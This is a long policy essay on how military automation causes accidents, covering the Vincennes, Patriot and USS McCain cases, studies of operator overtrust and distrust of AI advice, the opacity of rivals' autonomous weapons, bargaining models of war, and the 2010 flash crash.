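There are two competing explanations for the report that the airliner was descending. The first is that operators mistook the shrinking distance to the aircraft for a shrinking altitude. The second is that they got information about the wrong aircraft because Aegis had changed the number identifying the airliner on its screens. The airliner started as 4474, but Aegis may have automatically switched it to 4131, the number the Sides was using for it, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have been told about the jet, which was descending.

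If the crew misread the data, Jaffe's indicator would have helped. If they asked about the wrong aircraft, it might have made things worse by confirming that "4474" was going down. Ding's answer to that second mistake is that Aegis should have alerted operators when it changed an aircraft's number. Either way, calling the shootdown a case of distrust seems wrong, because nobody appears to have looked at the correct altitude and rejected it.

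The comparison with the Sides does not settle the argument either. That ship was not in a gunfight and did not have Aegis, so its crew was calmer and used different displays. Either difference could explain the crew's better judgment. The official report on the Vincennes runs to 153 pages and mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times, but it never mentions RCA.

### Three explanations of such accidents

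Ding's account competes with two older theories. Normal accident theory, on which Scharre relies, traces accidents to two conflicting demands. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways that only people close to the problem can understand, so those people need freedom to act. In a tightly coupled system, one fault leads to the next so quickly that control has to be centralised. No organisation can fully satisfy both demands, so a system that is complex and tightly coupled will have accidents. In 1979, for example, a training tape and a brief circuit failure combined to make American warning computers report a major Soviet nuclear attack.

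Supporters of high reliability theory are more optimistic. They point to aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, where crews manage dangerous technology with very few accidents. They attribute this safety record to organisations that learn from small failures, defer to experienced people whatever their rank, and let those people depart from procedure when necessary.

Ding argues that both theories start too late, after the weapon has reached its users. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor writes the requirements, designs and builds the product, and lets users try it near the end. Ding expects that, as a result, displays will confuse their users, developers will never learn how crews actually operate the system, and users will find flaws when they are too expensive to fix.

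| | Normal accident theory | High reliability theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | An interaction between parts that nobody foresaw | A mistake that a poorly prepared crew lets grow | A predictable problem that developers left in place |
| Decisions that matter most | How complex and tightly coupled the system is | How the unit trains and operates | What officials and contractors agreed years earlier |
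| What should help | Simpler systems with more slack | Experienced crews that learn from small failures | Users involved from the start of design |

The failure of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War illustrates Ding's theory. Because of a timing error in the software, the battery tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. It failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long.

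Normal accident theory explains this accident badly because the accident did not result from an unforeseeable interaction. Ding also argues that a better organisation could not have prevented it. That is less convincing, because an army that told its crews about known faults could have ordered regular restarts.

### Ding's four cases

Ding's main test used the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns, a collision at sea and an airlift. He deliberately picked accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories, and looked for evidence that only his own theory would predict, such as a known flaw that more training could not have fixed. He also asked whether early design decisions had created the complexity or the unprepared crews that are the causes of accidents in the older theories. His sources included declassified documents and interviews with people who built and tested the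 systems.

The Patriot case partly supports him. The IFF problem was well known, and he traces its persistence to a modernisation programme that began in 1985. But he concedes that the false track in the F-18 case fits normal accident theory better. Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles, and developers would have struggled to discover this in advance.

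In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the commander had put the navigation system into backup mode, which let several stations on the ship take over the steering. The crew then lost track of which station controlled which propeller.

The system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles. Some operators regularly switched the touch screen off to avoid changing course by accident, and in a later survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing for human users.

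The crew was also exhausted and poorly trained, as high reliability theory would predict. But the commander was used to running the system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automatic functions, and backup mode removed built-in safeguards. High reliability theory usually counts such freedom to depart from procedure as a strength.

The evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 is the favourable case. The US Air Force scheduled flights with software from its own development team, Kessel Run, which worked in short cycles and constantly consulted users. The operation moved more than 120,000 people on 2,627 flights, far more traffic than the designers had planned for. When the software began to fail, the team fixed it within 12 hours with the help of users in the air operations centre.

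### What four cases cannot show

Three accidents after waterfall development and one success after a more flexible process fit Ding's theory, but they aren't enough to estimate how much the waterfall method raises the risk. He would also need waterfall systems that had no accidents and flexibly developed ones that did. Many waterfall systems must have avoided accidents, since the method was the Pentagon's standard practice. Patriot itself engaged nine real missiles in 2003 with the same software that endangered friendly aircraft.

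Another difficulty is that investigators can trace almost any accident to a design decision if they go back far enough. The evidence of bad design is strongest where someone objected at the time, as Jaffe did, or where tests had already revealed the flaw. It is weaker where the only sign is that a crew later made a mistake.

Ding acknowledges that all his cases are American and that Kessel Run's success comes from a single mission. Scheduling software is also far less dangerous than a weapon, since a mistake in Kabul might have sent a plane to the wrong airport but would not have fired a missile. Frequent updates would also keep making a weapon's test record obsolete, which is hardly a problem for scheduling software. Users could instead shape a weapon mostly at the prototype stage, before the long trials begin.

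The cases show that bad design can contribute to accidents and that investigators who look only at crews will miss it, but they don't show that the other theories are wrong. Hawley, who knows Patriot best, draws on all three. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents, says that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations, and criticises the Pentagon's "irreversible waterfall". But his 1992 warning counts against calling them normal accidents, because he had foreseen this kind of error. He says that specialists can predict which kinds of mistakes people will make with a system, but not when or how often.

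### The operator's shrinking role

The Patriot and the Vincennes may be unusual cases among automated air defence systems. To see how widespread automation had become, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Of these, 11 are short-range systems, 11 defend a wider area and 6 defend against ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded the automatic functions, upgrades over time and, where they could find it, the time between detecting a target and engaging it. Several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode.

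Bode and Watts conclude that the operator has gone from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. This happened gradually, as successive updates each gave the machine a little more to do, until operators had few tasks left but still had to understand a very complex system and correct it within seconds. Bode and Watts also argue that armed forces have come to accept this arrangement as normal without ever openly deciding to.

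The catalogue draws on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and its authors describe the entries as indicative. It can show what a system can do, but seldom how crews use it, because rules of engagement are mostly secret. A navy may own a gun with a six-second automatic mode and rarely switch it on. The claim about operators therefore depends heavily on the accidents the authors also studied, and they chose those cases because something had gone wrong.

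Poor communications may have mattered as much as automation in these accidents. Like the battery that hit the Tornado, the crews that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020 seem to have lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. It is unclear whether either of these two crews was using an automatic mode.

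People also make such mistakes when software plays little part. In 1994, two F-15 fighters shot down two Army Black Hawk helicopters in the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War, according to TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*.

### The argument that common fears miss the real risks

In his paper for CNA, Lewis is less worried about autonomous weapons than Bode and Watts are. He examined four common fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He judged that the problems described in these fears pose little real risk of civilian deaths or friendly fire. Some of the fears are based on a general, human-like AI, which he considered distant in 2018. Others are based on the idea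 of a weapon acting alone, whereas armed forces control every use of force through planning, rules of engagement, training and legal review.

His evidence for the second point comes from Afghanistan, where the international force reduced the civilian casualties it caused. Commanders changed their guidance and planned more carefully, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. A commander could similarly make up for an autonomous weapon's weaknesses by restricting where and when it is used.

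AI has become much more general since 2018, which weakens the first part of the argument. The second part does not depend on forecasts, but the Tornado case poses a problem for it, because layers of protection help only if they don't fail together. Patriot's safeguards included rules of engagement, flight corridors, IFF and a chain of command, and the British board found faults in nearly all of them.

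The dangers of autonomous weapons that Lewis takes seriously include overconfident operators, lost communications, poor training data and tests designed for older kinds of software. These are more mundane than the dangers raised in the public debate, which he compares to an oil company that made its staff put lids on their coffee cups and three years later suffered the Deepwater Horizon disaster. He and Hawley largely agree about overconfidence.

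### What carries over to systems that learn

Any classifier that checks enough civilian objects, as in a crowded sky, can produce many false targets even if its error rate is low. For example, a trained network that rarely mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one will still produce many false targets on a road with thousands of civilian lorries. Any kind of software can also have confusing displays, misunderstood modes and known faults that nobody fixes. Patriot's automatic mode had a problem close to distribution shift, because its logic came from a system built for a much emptier sky.

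A learning system is harder to investigate and repair. The British board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. According to the Ministry of Defence, people had programmed the criteria into Patriot's computer, although Bode and Watts describe its targeting algorithm as trained on a data set. A trained network has no such criteria to narrow, and retraining it to recognise Tornados may cause new mistakes elsewhere. Lewis adds that some systems may continue to change in use, so that the weapon in the field differs somewhat from the one that passed the tests.

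Machine learning could also remove some of the old causes of error. The battery that hit the Tornado had only a flight path and a missing radio reply to identify it by. A network trained on camera images might have recognised it as a jet with two people in it, at least in good visibility. Soldiers mistaking civilians for fighters is a major cause of civilian casualties, and Lewis thinks AI could reduce the number of these mistakes.

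The earlier accidents are least informative about deliberate deception. Nobody seems to have been trying to trick Patriot into firing at the Tornado or Aegis into mislabelling an airliner. An enemy who has studied a trained network might try to deceive it, and the accident record is no guide to how often that would work.

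## How operators come to trust a new weapon too much or too little

People act on what they believe about a weapon's reliability, and early in deployment that belief can be badly wrong. Suppose an operator and a machine each judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and the operator alone is right 80% of the time. When they disagree and nothing else shows which is right, the operator should side with whichever is more accurate. If the machine is right 70% of the time but the operator believes it is right 90% of the time, the operator will defer to it in every disagreement, and accuracy will drop from 80% to 70%. If the machine is right 90% of the time but the operator believes it is right only 70% of the time, the operator will always overrule it, and accuracy will stay at 80% instead of rising to 90%.

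Trusting a machine too much leads to what psychologists call automation bias. Operators may follow the machine's bad advice, which is an error of commission, or miss a danger because the machine gave no warning, which is an error of omission. Distrust leads to algorithm aversion. A crew may ignore a correct warning or veto a justified shot at an incoming missile, and a commander may leave a better weapon in storage.

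Each mistake loses ten percentage points in this example, but in combat one may be much worse than the other. Distrusting the gun may be the worse mistake for a ship's crew under missile attack, while overtrusting it may be worse for a crew near a civilian airport.

### Horowitz's three stages

Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes how beliefs about a technology and its real effectiveness change over time. In the first stage, people expect more from the technology than it can deliver. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous time to field a new system, because people who think it will solve everything are less likely to look for its errors. Disappointments and accidents then lead to a trust gap, in which expectations have fallen but the technology has kept improving. The main risk at this stage is that armed forces will not use helpful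 technology, such as software that could help them recognise a false alarm sooner. In the third stage, called calibration, knowledge and experience bring beliefs into line with performance.

The model resembles the Gartner hype cycle used in business, in which inflated expectations give way to disillusionment and then to steady, productive use.

Horowitz illustrates the trust gap with the Union Army in the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature technologies when the war began, but leading Union generals did not trust them and preferred familiar muzzle-loaders for their soldiers. Horowitz cites research by Adam Jungdahl and Julia Macdonald that found the delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the army's performance.

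Horowitz calls his curve "notional". It has no measured scale, and it doesn't predict how long a stage will last. He also applies it mainly to nuclear stability, where operators can learn only so much from experience. The crew of a nuclear early-warning system may never see a real attack, so it can learn about the system's false alarms but not about its failures to detect missiles. An army that launches thousands of drones could learn much faster how far to trust them, provided it finds out what each drone hit.

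### Whether the stages must come in this order

The Union Army example shows a trust gap but not the sequence, because Horowitz describes no earlier period in which the generals expected too much of the new rifles. He acknowledges that some technologies never go through a period of hype. Expectations of DVD players, for example, rose gradually as the players improved. Officials were at first cautious about the Patriot missile system's automatic mode, and overconfidence came later. Horowitz attributes the system's 2003 shootdowns to automation bias. He also warns of "backsliding", in which early accidents turn a bureaucracy against a technology as a whole.

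Different people in the same armed force can also be at different stages. Horowitz expects some conflict between governments eager to adopt AI and officers reluctant to use unproven technology. A software update that makes a weapon worse can leave an experienced crew trusting it too much, even without any hype. The three stages therefore work better as descriptions of how people's beliefs about a weapon compare with its actual performance than as a timetable.

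### What people know about AI

Trust may depend on the user's knowledge as well as the technology's age. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

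In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people close to the average score, which was low, and fell to 16% among people with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, overtrust among people who know a little, and a better balance among experts. The people most inclined to follow the AI's advice were therefore fairly typical members of the public.

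Switching alone does not show overtrust, however, because someone who switches to a correct answer has used the machine well. By that measure, the experts look more averse to the AI than the novices. Better evidence for the claim about experts comes from participants who had done badly during practice. Among them, accuracy in using the AI's advice was higher for those with more background in AI, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

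This order also differs from the one in Horowitz's later model, since aversion comes before overtrust. Both can be true, because one compares people with different knowledge at one point in time and the other follows a community over the life of a technology. A unit that receives new recruits every year may always have some members who know just enough to be overconfident.

### West Point cadets and the public

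In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To study overtrust, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

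| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted estimates are uncertain, but their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets).

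The aversion figures are harder to accept, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The analysis covers 1,592 easy rounds with AI advice for the public and 516 for the cadets, close to the totals of about 1,560 and 520 that the design should have produced. Someone who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with would then count as rejecting its advice. If so, the true rates of aversion are well below 45%, and the experiment doesn't show whether cadets and the public differ in aversion. The overtrust figures would probably be higher for both groups if they covered only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer.

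Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it, though they say they cannot prove this. The cadets differed from the public in other ways. They were all students at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and 72% of them were male, compared with 43% of the public. They were also better at the task. The public's practice score was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The cadets also took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more widespread.

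The statistical adjustment covers sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, but not nationality or the date of the survey. Background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the case that knowledge of AI explains the cadets' advantage. Other possible explanations are general military training, the academy's selection of students, and differences in nationality or survey date.

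Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, which is reasonable if such descriptions are accurate. In this experiment, though, the description carried no information, because the advice was right or wrong at random however the adviser was described. If a developer overstates what 300 clean trials have shown, disciplined users may be the most likely to be misled.

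### Advice that people cannot check

Overtrust can be much stronger when people cannot check the machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or allies. After a humanlike robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

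The robot's opinions were random, though participants didn't know this. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were 72.1% accurate, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8%. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

Participants who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answers than those who did not, and people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds. The crew of a new weapon can be in a similar position if they rarely learn what was at the place they attacked.

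Participants took the task seriously. They were more willing to change an answer from enemy to ally than from ally to enemy, which suggests reluctance to kill even in a simulation. But the task tested memory of images and was not a realistic targeting task, so the 58.3% figure is not an estimate of how often a drone crew would defer to its software.

### Why a more accurate machine can produce more overtrust

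Better machines may not solve the problem. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

Operators probably check a reliable machine less because checking takes effort. An operator who has checked a machine a hundred times and found no mistake may reasonably conclude that the next check is a waste of time. The operator also gets less practice at recognising mistakes. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Kahn and colleagues note that today's AI often fails by producing something plausible but false.

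Suppose one machine is wrong 10% of the time, and its wary operators catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of its decisions are uncorrected mistakes. A better machine is wrong only 2% of the time, but its operators have relaxed and catch just 10% of the errors, so 1.8% of its decisions are uncorrected mistakes. The machine's error rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the rate of uncorrected mistakes has fallen by only a tenth.

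The danger is greater when conditions change. If an enemy's new camouflage raises the better machine's error rate to 10%, and its operators still catch only a tenth of the errors, 9% of decisions will be uncorrected errors. At the same error rate, the wary operators of the worse machine would leave only 2% of decisions wrong.

People can perform worse with a reliable automated aid than without one. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz describes, participants who monitored instruments with a very reliable but imperfect aid performed worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

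Accuracy is still desirable. A machine that is wrong once in 10,000 decisions would outperform both machines above even if nobody checked it. But an owner who tests a weapon and its crew separately may overestimate how well they will work together. Lyell and Coiera's finding also suggests making the machine fail more often in exercises than in normal use, so that crews keep looking for errors. If it fails too often, though, they may stop trusting it altogether.

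### What senior officers say they would trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a war against a major power. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. After each description, the officers rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

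Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust most, with the highest number lowering it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Raising precision from moderate to maximum increased trust by 0.11, and international regulation increased it by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person, and the officers were especially wary of full autonomy in strikes. Fully autonomous systems still averaged 0.59, slightly on the trusting side of the scale.

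These answers mostly look like sensible judgments, not blind faith or blanket rejection. There were exceptions, such as the officer whose answer nearly matched the definition of algorithm aversion: "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Officers in the experiment knew how precise the technology was and how many civilians it had killed. These facts are missing in early deployment, when a commander may have only a developer's estimate. The experiment also recorded officers' answers rather than their behavior. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko reports nearly 100 high-quality responses from a convenience sample that did not represent the US military as a whole.

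People may also resist a machine's moral judgment more than its reading of an image. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, found that participants often refused to credit an AI adviser even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

### Soldiers who call in air support

Soldiers were reluctant to rely on drones even when a human pilot was flying them. Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 American controllers and observers who direct air strikes from the ground, asking whether they would prefer support from a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). When the risk was high for both aircrew and ground troops, 63% preferred the crewed aircraft.

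Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Better performance might raise confidence without producing trust, and they could not find the point at which confidence became trust.

Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, blamed inexperience for soldiers' preference for crewed aircraft. Howard had directed both crewed aircraft and drones in Iraq. They pointed out that drones had caused only one documented friendly-fire incident involving American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft, but conceded that there were also many more crewed aircraft. Without knowing how many missions each flew in support of ground troops, we can't tell which was safer, or whether the soldiers' preference was a mistake. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) likewise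 predicted that troops would learn to trust drones.

If experience reduces distrust, controllers who had worked more with drones should have liked them more. Macdonald and Schneider found a small difference in that direction, but it could easily have been due to chance. This was a weak test, because drones accounted for only 20% of the average respondent's work. The respondents had also recruited one another through their contacts, and the survey ended in early 2015. The survey is therefore an example of distrust, but it does not prove that the distrust was unjustified or would last.

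### When doing nothing means firing

The aircraft experiments tested advice to people, not weapons that act alone. Participants who ignored the adviser kept their own first answer, so reluctance to change it protected them from bad advice. A supervised autonomous weapon fires unless someone stops it, so the same reluctance could let a mistaken attack go ahead. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, but this does not show that they would be quicker to stop a weapon.

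Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only errors of commission. Errors of omission may matter more for supervised weapons, because the operator's main task is to notice what the machine has missed.

Participants in these experiments were not in danger. Fear and haste might make a real crew defer to the machine more, while the prospect of killing civilians might make the crew hesitate. The beliefs that matter may also be those of someone other than the operator. Kahn and colleagues point out that if soldiers are instructed in standing procedures to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the results could be bad even if no individual operator is biased. With an unsupervised weapon, the relevant beliefs are those of the person who decides to launch it.

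Studies of soldiers using real equipment could answer some of these questions, but they are at an early stage. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army project that collected data from 114 soldiers in settings from tabletop exercises to live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots. In one exercise, 18 soldiers in three groups used drones to drop training rounds until all three drones had broken. Success varied between the groups. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aimed it properly and finished a round of practice. The soldiers filled in questionnaires about trust before and after training, but the researchers concluded from earlier exercises that their questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust.

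## Not knowing what an opponent's autonomous systems will do

The owner of a weapon can test it and question its crew, but an opponent usually has to judge it from outside. Suppose a frigate meets an armed, uncrewed boat from a rival navy. The frigate's captain needs to know what the boat can do, such as whether it can hit a ship ten kilometres away, and what rules it follows when someone approaches it, jams its radio or fires a warning shot. The captain also needs to know whether a person can stop the boat, because a call to the rival's headquarters might then prevent an attack. If nobody can stop it, the captain would do better to turn away at once.

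A captain may know the exact range of the missiles on an opponent's autonomous boat but not what would make the boat fire them. A captain who misjudges the boat's rules for firing may provoke an attack with a manoeuvre that seemed harmless, which is a different risk from misjudging its capability and starting a fight that the captain may lose.

### What an outsider can observe

Cold War arms control relied heavily on counting missiles and warheads. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that counting is useless for autonomy, because an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside and differ only by a checkbox on an operator's screen.

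Photographs of the boat would show its radar and missile launchers. How well it uses them depends on its recognition software, which an update could improve or degrade overnight. Its rules of engagement are also settings, which the owner may make cautious in peacetime and looser in a crisis, so the captain would learn little from watching the boat operate cautiously for years. Radio traffic would reveal a link to the shore, but not whether a person has to approve an attack. Radio silence might mean that the boat is acting alone or just that it is avoiding detection.

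Inspections would hardly help states predict what an opponent's autonomous weapons will do. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would let outsiders examine the software that runs its weapons, and an owner could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. They suggest fitting weapons with "glass boxes", secure recorders that store sensor data and the commands passed between a weapon and its operators. Other states could ask for the record after a suspicious attack. It might settle who was in control, but too late to help a commander during the encounter.

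According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), human pilots remotely fly most of the drones in the war in Ukraine, and outsiders can detect the drones' manufacture and deployment. The paper predicts that a shift to autonomous drones will add "severe verification difficulty". Rivals will still be able to count the drones, but they will learn less from the count about what the drones can do.

Software is in one respect easier to learn about than a missile because, as Altmann and Sauer note, it is effortless to copy and vulnerable to theft over computer networks. A rival with a stolen copy could run it in simulation and might learn the boat's rules better than its operators know them, at least until the next update.

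### Why owners keep the answers secret

A government could announce how its boats behave, but this would help an enemy defeat them. If the boats ignore anything slower than ten knots, an enemy who knows this will approach at nine. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes this dilemma in weapons testing, where realistic tests in the open would show rivals what a weapon can do but also give them information to exploit.

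The owner of a poor weapon has the opposite incentive, to make it seem better than it is. Rivals know about both incentives, so they have reason to doubt whatever an owner tells them.

### How secrecy can prevent a deal

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments sometimes fail to reach one.

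Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of sea that they could divide. The winner of a war would take all of it. A believes that it would win with probability p_A, while B believes that A would win with probability p_B. Fighting would cost them c_A and c_B, in the same units as the prize.

A expects a war to be worth p_A − c_A and will reject any smaller share. B expects a war to be worth 1 − p_B − c_B, so it will let A have at most p_B + c_B. If A's minimum is higher than B's maximum, no peaceful division satisfies both. This happens when

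p_A − p_B > c_A + c_B.

Bargaining fails when A rates its chances of winning higher than B does, by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

| Cost to each side | p_A | p_B | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | No |

With costs of 0.1 each, a disagreement of 0.1 leaves room for a deal, but a disagreement of 0.3 does not. The last row has the same beliefs as the first, but the combined cost of fighting falls to 0.08, as it might with uncrewed forces. That is less than the disagreement, so there is no room for a deal.

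The formula does not explain why the two sides disagree. Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information would make the same estimate, so each must know something that the other doesn't. Both could gain by sharing what they know, but they have the incentives to hide and exaggerate described above. A weak state can also boast as easily as a strong one and would make the same claims, so the listener learns nothing from them.

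Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought that Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own army's recent reforms, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality. If "almost certain" means 90%, the two sides' estimates of Russia's chance of winning differed by 40 percentage points, and their combined costs of fighting would have had to be at least 40% of the value of the prize to leave room for a deal.

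Autonomous weapons could make such disagreements more common because their quality depends heavily on software that only the owner can test. This could happen before the weapons are in service, since the model depends on what governments believe. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) likewise argues that uncertainty about the weapons' capabilities and timelines raises the risk of escalation even before anyone deploys them.

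Ignorance of an opponent's weapons can also make a deal easier to reach. Suppose each side fears that the other's secret weapons are excellent, so A puts its own chance of winning at 0.4 and B puts A's chance at 0.6. With war costs of 0.1 each, both would accept any share for A between 0.3 and 0.7. Fearon adds that this range is wider for states that dislike gambling. His model therefore suggests that uncertainty helps prevent war when it makes governments pessimistic, but raises the risk of war when each trusts its own secret weapons too much.

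### War without disagreement about the odds

War can also start when both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose they agree that A has an even chance of winning and that fighting would cost A 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute. But A doesn't know whether B's boats can fight without crews. If they can, war would cost B only 0.1, and B would concede at most 0.6. If they can't, war would cost B 0.4, and B would concede up to 0.9.

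A could safely demand 0.6. But if it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, it does better on average by demanding 0.9. Half the time B gives in and A gets 0.9, and the other half B fights, which is worth 0.4 to A. The average is 0.65, so a rational A accepts an even chance of war because it can't see what is in B's software.

### Whether uncrewed forces make war cheap enough

The last row of the table assumes that uncrewed forces cut the cost of war by 60%. That is a large reduction, because the cost includes ruined ports and lost trade as well as crew deaths. If crew deaths make up only a fifth of the cost, eliminating them lowers each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.08, and the first pair of beliefs still allows a deal. A 60% cut is more plausible in a skirmish between patrol boats than in an invasion. But Fearon measures costs relative to the prize, so the same losses matter less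 when more is at stake.

Altmann and Sauer expect uncrewed weapons to make using force more tempting, especially for democracies, where casualties are politically damaging. They concede that governments don't necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap. They worry more about the combination of low casualties, low costs and swarms that can attack from many directions at once. Such swarms would be hard to defend against, which would favour whoever struck first.

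### Two systems that each work as designed

Opposing machines could also start shooting before anyone decides to fight, whereas the bargaining model treats war as a decision. Suppose A's boats point a targeting radar at any armed vessel within five kilometres, as a precaution. B's boats fire on anything that keeps a targeting radar on them for ten seconds. Both rules are defensible, and both sides' boats pass their tests. When the two fleets meet, B's boats open fire, even though neither software team has made a programming error.

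Suppose A's software answers an attack with *a* times as many shots as it received, and B's software answers with *b* times as many. The number of shots then changes by a factor of *a* × *b* with each full round of the exchange. If A chooses *a* = 0.8, it always fires fewer shots than it received. If *b* = 1.1, the factor is 0.88 and the shooting dies down, but if *b* = 1.5, the factor is 1.2 and after ten rounds the volleys are about six times as large. However thoroughly A tests its own software, it can't know which of these will happen without knowing *b*.

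Altmann and Sauer conclude that rivals can't test the interactions between their autonomous systems beforehand. They also point out that false signs of an attack, such as a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, could trigger these interactions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that systems that do well when tested alone could produce catastrophic results together.

But A could run simulations against many imagined opponents. It would find that *a* = 0.8 is safe only if *b* is below 1.25, and it could add a limit on the total number of shots. Such simulations can't reveal B's real rules, but they can show which ones matter most. The danger also depends on both sides having automated their responses, and Altmann and Sauer accept that this kind of escalation would not arise against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

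### The flash crash

Automated systems already interact badly in commerce. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs responded to each other's prices until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, initially bought many of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that they traded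 more than 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, so the program offered its contracts for sale faster.

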